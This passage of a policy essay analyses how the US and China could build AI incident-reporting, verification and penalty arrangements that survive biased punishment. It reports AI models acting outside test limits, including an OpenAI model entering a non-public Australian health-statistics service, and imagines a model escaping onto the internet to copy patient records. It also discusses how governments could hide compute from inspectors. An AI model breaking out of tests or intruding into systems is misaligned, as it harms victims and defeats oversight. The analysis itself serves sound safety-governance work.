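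The long silence before 2026 is harder to explain by payoffs alone. If both governments gain from warning each other about accidents, they would have gained in 2025 too, yet they held no official talks on AI that year. Group bias or fear could be part of the reason, but so could the arrival of a new administration, the trade war between the two countries, and the fact that AI systems had caused fewer serious incidents. Bessent's remark that "nothing else would matter" if China won is similarly ambiguous. In the moratorium model, it amounts to a very high W, the value of winning, but W could be high because of expected military danger or because Bessent would hate to see China win.

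### The same conduct by different developers

Separating these explanations would require comparing how Washington treated three developers that did the same thing, one American, one from an allied country such as Britain and one Chinese. The conduct should have no military value. Suppose that during testing each developer's model breaks into a hospital's records, and each developer reports it within a week. The table shows how Washington would be expected to treat the foreign developers compared with the American one.

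| Explanation | British developer | Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for compatriots | Harsher | Harsher, by about as much |
| Group bias that rivalry makes stronger | Slightly harsher | Much harsher |
| Expected threat | About the same | Harsher when relations are tense |
| Payoffs | About the same | About the same, unless China gains from the breach |

The British case matters most because, without it, a researcher who found that Chinese developers were treated harshly could not tell whether Americans were reacting to foreigners or to rivals. As in the punishment experiments, it would also help to include rivals that had done nothing wrong, and to run the comparison in Beijing with an American company as the rival.

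Legal powers complicate the comparison. A US regulator can fine an American company through the courts and demand its documents, but against a company in Hangzhou it may have only sanctions and bans, which look harsher even if the officials choosing them are fair. Security agencies also exist largely to deal with foreign threats, so they will publish more warnings about foreign companies than about domestic ones, whatever their staff feel about foreigners.

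There seems to be no complete set of three cases, but there are several partial ones. The closest is from Italy, where the data protection authority has blocked both an American and a Chinese chatbot over privacy. It blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and the service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI gave users more information and control over their data. The authority blocked DeepSeek in January 2025, after its operators responded to questions by denying that they operated in Italy or that European law applied to them.

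Italy blocked ChatGPT even though the US is its ally, so it did not show strong favouritism towards allies. The companies' replies are enough to explain why one block ended quickly. This is modest evidence that a regulator with a clear rule can treat an ally's developer and a rival's developer alike. However, Italy is not competing to lead the world in AI, and the comparison doesn't include its own developers.

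Distillation offers a weaker comparison. In 2023, Stanford University researchers trained a model, Alpaca, on 52,000 examples produced by an OpenAI model. They released it for non-commercial use only, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to build competitors. No security agency issued a warning about Stanford, but Alpaca was a small academic project whose makers were open about their methods. The Chinese companies are accused of distilling models secretly, commercially and on a huge scale. A fair comparison would require an American or European company that distilled a competitor's model on a similar scale, in breach of that competitor's terms.

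US cooperation on AI testing also allows a partial comparison between Britain and China. The American and British safety institutes agreed in April 2024 to develop tests for AI models together. With China, the United States had only got to the point of expecting to exchange testing practices by November 2026. A simple preference for compatriots would not explain this gap, because it would lead Americans to treat Britain and China about the same. Any of the other three explanations in the table could account for it. If Washington withheld even tests that are harmless to share, such as tests of whether chatbots encourage self-harm, payoffs would become a poor explanation.

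The most promising case so far began in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, among other things, but that doesn't show that the Australian incident prompted the investigation. There is no known similar intrusion by a Chinese model. Bessent has called Chinese models "dangerous" because attackers use them, but a person misusing a model is a different problem from a model breaking in during its developer's own tests.

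If the incident channel works, it could provide the missing cases. Each alert would describe what a model did, who developed it and whom it harmed, and both governments would have to decide how to respond. Researchers could compare how Washington treats a Chinese lab that reported an intrusion with how it treats OpenAI, but only if at least one government let them see the alerts.

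## Agreements that could survive biased punishment

An agreement needs little goodwill if people with ordinary biases can carry it out without undermining it. The United States and China could check whether a breach happened before reacting, agree in advance to limit retaliation, let outsiders help protect foreign victims, and share only safety knowledge that a rival can't easily misuse. Some of these measures would require both countries to give up power.

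### Checking before reacting

In the spring of 2026, an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a false report that the ship was taking parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and realised it was baseless. CNN reported the episode in September, citing four sources, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. The Pentagon declined to comment.

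A second reader may have prevented an armed confrontation, and the new US–China incident channel could provide a similar check between governments. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks the two sides need to accept that they share vulnerabilities but don't have to trust each other first. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) report that he advises naming contacts, agreeing on classes of incident and setting emergency procedures. Lim and Kok also recall that US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

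The two governments have not settled who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report, according to Huxiu. If each decides alone, officials may treat their own side's accidents as minor and the other side's as threats. A measurable trigger, such as a model entering a computer system abroad without permission, would leave less room for such bias.

An alert also contains only what its sender chooses to reveal. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, therefore classes the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other, rather than as arms control. A government needs inspections to find out whether an alert is true or whether a silent rival is hiding something.

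### What inspectors can and can't see

New AI chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think governments could follow every new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors there could count the chips by their unique identifiers, look for tampering, and compare the building's electricity use with what the declared chips should need. Unexplained electricity use could mean that the building contains undeclared chips.

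Finding an unregistered data centre is harder, and the difficulty depends on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten measure size in Nvidia H100s, which are powerful AI chips.

| Size in H100s or equivalent | Visible from outside | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling plant too large for an ordinary building of that size | Mostly |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | Rarely |
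| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | No |

The table assumes that nobody is hiding the building. A government that tried to hide it might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million existing chips have no traceable owner.

Research is even harder to police. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis which found that about half of the algorithmic improvements behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments on fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every computing cluster that small. A limit on very large training runs is therefore much easier to verify than a ban on looking for better algorithms, although researchers need more chips to learn whether an idea works at full scale.

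Rival governments may also want proof that each other's models passed a safety test, without having to reveal their own. *Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) proposes running the test inside a secure section of a chip. The developer loads its model and the auditor loads the test, neither can see what the other has loaded, and the hardware signs the result for a public register. The signature would show that the test ran on that model, but not that the test was any good or that the model would behave as well outside the test. The Chinese government might also doubt a signature from an American-designed chip.

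*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence could provide some assurance soon. Security features inside chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, and sensors that measure chip activity all need more research, and until that is done a determined government could probably get around them.

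Combining independent methods of detecting breaches can reduce errors. Suppose each of three methods catches 80% of real breaches and wrongly reports a breach 5% of the time. If governments acted only when at least two methods agreed, they would catch 90% of breaches and face false alarms only 0.7% of the time. These figures hold only if the methods' errors are unrelated. If the same suspicious analysts interpret all three, the errors will tend to coincide, so people from outside the accusing country should interpret at least one.

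Verification may also become less useful as an agreement ages. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower six months behind it, both of which pause AI development while their stocks of chips keep growing. A follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch the paused leader, but one that cheated two years later would need less than six, because it would have far more computing power. The leader would then have less time to notice and respond, so deterring a breach takes more monitoring as the pause goes on. In Gan's main example, the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the pause unworkable from the first day. The figures depend on assumed payoffs, but the direction is plausible, and it weakens the case for the five-year pause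 that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed.

### How measurement settled a dispute over nuclear tests

During the Cold War, a measurement error led one bloc to suspect the other of cheating. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate didn't ratify the treaty for 16 years, but both governments promised to respect the limit in the meantime. American scientists estimated the size of Soviet explosions from their seismic waves, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration repeatedly accused Moscow of probable violations.

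Geology explained much of the disagreement. The rock under the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of a seismic wave's energy than the rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore looked larger than an equal explosion in Nevada, and American estimates of Soviet tests tended to be too high because they were based on Nevada. People could make this mistake without disliking Russians, although officials who already expected cheating had little reason to question it.

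In 1986, an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to put seismic instruments near each country's test site. In 1988, the two governments held the Joint Verification Experiment, in which Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August and Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. The American method determined the size of an explosion from how fast its shock wave crushed a cable in a hole near the bomb. In 1990, the governments signed new rules that allowed such measurements at larger tests, and the treaty finally took effect that December.

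No court or fine enforced the limit. Each side could detect large explosions from its own territory, and each knew that the other could resume bigger tests if it saw cheating. The United States kept to the limit even while accusing the Soviet Union of breaking it. Similarly, the most successful players in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment typically ignored a first apparent defection.

The comparison with AI is imperfect, because instruments around the world can detect a nuclear explosion but not a training run. The dispute also took far longer to settle than the 19 months that Gan's pause holds. Still, the two governments could prepare for a similar dispute by measuring a few training runs together now, to learn what an honest one looks like in the other country's data centres.

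### Penalties that both sides know in advance

Officials angry about a foreign breach will find it harder to overreact if they have already agreed on the penalty. The schedule below is an invented example of what they might agree on.

| Breach by a developer | Penalty | When the penalty ends |
|---|---|---|
| First breach, reported within three days | Extra inspections | After 3 months without another breach |
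| First breach, concealed | Extra inspections and no large training runs | After 6 months |
| Second breach within two years | No large training runs and loss of some chips | Training may resume after 12 months |

The end dates matter because some people, like the harshest Swiss students, want retribution more than better behaviour, and because the combination of false alarms and long retaliation did the most damage in the earlier calculations. Starting gently also has a good record. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that communities that had successfully shared fisheries or irrigation water for generations tended to punish a first offence lightly and repeated ones more heavily.

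A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), lists remedies of increasing severity. Its executive council could order more monitoring, make a country give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. The draft aims for rulings within hours or days, so that governments will wait for a decision before acting alone. It is reasonable to hope they will wait when an inspection report is missing, but less so after a suspected cyberattack, when a government may act within an hour.

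Rivals have used limited penalties before. In 1983, the United States spotted by satellite a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty didn't allow one. Washington stayed in the treaty but refused to complete a new agreement on nuclear arms until the Soviet Union corrected the violation. In 1989, Moscow admitted the breach and promised to dismantle the radar. Moscow knew how to end the penalty, although it took six years to work.

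Penalties should also give the punisher as little advantage as possible. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* describes an experiment in which observers punished outsiders more harshly when the researchers had reminded them of competition between groups and punishing was cheap enough to improve their relative position. A chip ban would give Washington this kind of advantage by slowing a competitor, while extra inspections would not.

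Gentle penalties may fail to deter a developer in a close race, though, because winning is worth more than any fine. A penalty could instead take away the time gained by the breach. A lab that trained illegally for three months could lose three months of training, which would roughly restore the earlier balance. But if inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the halt must last six months to cancel the expected gain, and a rival would then profit from a false accusation. The accused side therefore needs someone other than its accuser to judge the case, especially when the penalty is strong.

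### Harm abroad and judges from neither bloc

Governments may neglect foreign victims partly because nobody tells the victims' own government what happened. An agreement could require developers to report harm abroad to their own government and the victims' government at the same time.

Developers would comply only if they expected a smaller penalty for reporting an incident than for hiding it. Suppose reporting brings a penalty of 10, and others have a 20% chance of discovering a hidden incident. A penalty of 30 for concealment then averages only 6, so the developer stays silent. The penalty for concealment must exceed 50 to make reporting the better choice. If the foreign government punished a reported incident 55% too harshly, the concealment penalty would have to exceed 77.5. Over-punishment would then lead developers to hide more incidents, which would leave more victims neglected.

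Whistleblowers could help by raising the chance of discovery. If it rose to 50%, a penalty of 30 for concealment would be enough, as long as the foreign government didn't over-punish reported incidents. Scher suggests copying the American financial regulator's programme, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Judges from outside both blocs could address over-punishment and neglect. The World Trade Organization already does something similar for the United States and China. If a government ignores a ruling, arbitrators decide how much trade the injured country may restrict, up to the amount of harm it suffered. China asked in 2018 to retaliate against illegal American duties by about $7.0 billion a year, and in 2019 by about $2.4 billion a year. The arbitrators later allowed about $3.6 billion and $0.6 billion,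 respectively. China may have inflated its requests as a bargaining tactic, but without arbitrators it might have retaliated two to four times as much as the rules allowed.

Powerful states can block international judges or reject their rulings. The United States has blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. China rejected a 2016 ruling on the South China Sea, as the United States had rejected a 1986 ruling on its support for rebels in Nicaragua. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the target has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no government has ever used this power.

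A panel could start with less power, publishing only what happened and which penalty in the schedule applies, and leaving enforcement to the governments. This could still restrain them, because an official accused at home of being soft on China, or on America, could point to the panel's finding. The members would need some independence from both blocs, which is hard to find when so many countries depend on American protection, Chinese trade or both.

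There is little direct evidence that observers who belong to neither group would punish more fairly. Molenmaker and colleagues tested observers from one of two academic fields. In groups that mixed students from both fields, observers punished targets from the other field 40.5% of the time and targets from their own field 36.7% of the time. When each field had its own group, the rates were almost identical, at 39.5% and 39.3%, although observers still spent slightly more on punishing outsiders. Punishment may therefore be less biased in parallel national programmes under common rules than in a joint laboratory.

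### Choosing what to share

Safety research can make a rival stronger. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it safer but also more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) rates four areas of research on four dangers: cooperation might advance risky capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

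| Research area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes secrets | Gives opportunities for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols, such as standards for reporting incidents | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Ways to verify claims about AI systems | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations of what models can do | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
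| Shared infrastructure, such as computing clusters | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that protocols and verification are the easier areas for cooperation. Their conclusions rest on expert judgement rather than measurement, and they consider risks without comparing benefits. The categories are also broad. Testing whether a model gives false information reveals little of military value, but testing whether it can help build a biological weapon may require secret knowledge. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected in November falls into one of the riskier areas, so the governments would do well to begin with harmless tests.

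During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks for nuclear weapons, and the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution, and the country being observed could inspect the plane first. AI inspectors could similarly carry instruments that measure electricity use but can't copy a model.

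Some people want talks for reasons that have little to do with safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, who argues that without dialogue the United States can't understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. Chinese officials who read this could reasonably send experts who would reveal less. Talks can also provide cover for a race. Manoj Harjani, a Singaporean researcher, told Lim and Kok that the alert system would change little about the competition itself.

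The objection is fair, but a channel that prevents a mistaken attack is worth having even during a race. It would do harm if governments used it as an excuse to refuse limits on what developers build. One way to detect this is to check whether the talks lead to anything that requires a participant to spend time or money, such as letting inspectors into a data centre.

### Whether people can become less biased

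All these devices would work better if the people using them were less biased. Experiments have reduced group bias, sometimes by a lot, but few have shown that the change lasts.

A shared identity can have a large, immediate effect on whom people help. In a British experiment, the psychologist Mark Levine and colleagues had a runner fall over in front of Manchester United supporters. When the supporters had just been thinking about their love of the club, 3 out of 10 helped a runner in the shirt of Liverpool, their rivals. When they had instead been thinking about being football fans in general, 7 out of 10 did, but only 2 out of 9 helped a runner in a plain shirt. The groups were tiny, and the experiment tested the effect over only a few minutes. Engineers who saw AI safety as a common profession might likewise help colleagues in a rival bloc but be no kinder to people outside the profession.

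Contact between groups can have longer-lasting effects if it is sustained. In Iraq, the political scientist Salma Mousa randomly assigned Christian footballers displaced by Islamic State to all-Christian teams or teams that included Muslims. Six months after the league ended, Christians from the mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims. They were not clearly more willing to attend a mixed social event, so the change was largely confined to football.

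Short meetings are less effective. In *Assessing the Effects of a Real-Life Contact Intervention on Prejudice*, a meeting with LGBT people reduced prejudice immediately, but the effect was gone a week later. The paper cites a review in which only 8 of 28 experiments on face-to-face contact measured anything a day or more afterwards, and those 8 found much smaller effects. According to *Building Social Cohesion Through Intergroup Contact*, unpleasant contact can even make attitudes worse, so any negotiation that one side experiences as bullying carries that risk.

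Xiao and Li (2024), in *The effect of positive inter-group contact on cooperation*, studied a more relevant pair of groups. Among 322 young Taiwanese, those who reported more positive contact with mainland Chinese cooperated more in a trust game. Contact may have made them more cooperative, but cooperative people may also seek more contact.

Training people out of their biases looks less promising. *The use of virtual reality in studying prejudice and its reduction* describes a comparison of 17 brief methods for reducing non-Black people's unconscious preference for white people. Eight worked, but there was no sign that the effects lasted, and none consistently changed the preferences people openly admitted. Asking people to imagine another person's perspective was among the methods that failed.

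A common problem might help rival groups cooperate. In the psychologist Muzafer Sherif's 1954 summer camp experiment, two hostile groups of boys became friendlier after they had to work together, for instance to restore the camp's water supply. However, Sherif studied only 22 boys, with no comparison group, and the camp ended soon afterwards. Talking is less reliable, since it helps individuals cooperate more than it helps groups.

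The best practical option is probably a small team of American and Chinese inspectors who work together for years, as Mousa's footballers did for a season. They might come to trust each other even if their governments don't. A diplomatic dinner or an afternoon of bias training is unlikely to achieve much.

### One alert from first signal to closed case

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese lab Moonshot all acted outside the limits of their tests, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. Suppose the United States and China have adopted the reporting duty, panel and penalty schedule above. During a hacking test, a Chinese developer's model then escapes onto the internet and copies patient records from a clinic in Ohio.

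| Time | What should happen | How bias could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | The developer notices the traffic and shuts the model down | Staff don't look further because the victims are foreign |
| Hour 20 | The developer alerts both governments | It expects Washington to punish it harshly and stays silent |
| Hour 22 | American officials contact Beijing before retaliating | They assume that China ordered an attack |
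| Day 3 | The developer gives its logs to the panel | It fears that Americans will use them to copy its methods |
| Day 12 | The panel finds negligence but no attack | Washington accuses the panel of favouring China |
| Day 14 | The developer compensates the clinic and accepts extra inspections | Washington also punishes other Chinese developers |
| Day 104 | The inspections end and Washington lifts its restrictions | Officials keep the restrictions because they still want revenge |

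The riskiest moment is probably hour 22. American officials would be looking at an intrusion from a Chinese address and an embarrassed explanation from a foreign company, while their colleagues expected a firm response. The company's alert would be some evidence against a deliberate attack, because an attacker would be unlikely to report itself within a day, though a clever one might do so to gain time. Officials could block the developer's traffic at once to protect the clinic, and leave any penalty until the panel had seen the logs.

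A second difficulty is that sharing the logs might expose how the developer trains its models. The panel could read them in a secure room and publish only the route the model took, when staff noticed, and whether anyone had told it to enter the clinic. American investigators would then have to accept a finding based partly on evidence they couldn't see. They would be more willing to do so if the panel had already handled an American developer's accident in China under the same rule.

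The last step does not depend on goodwill if the restrictions expire automatically. An American official who wanted to keep them would then have to start a new case and show the panel a new breach.
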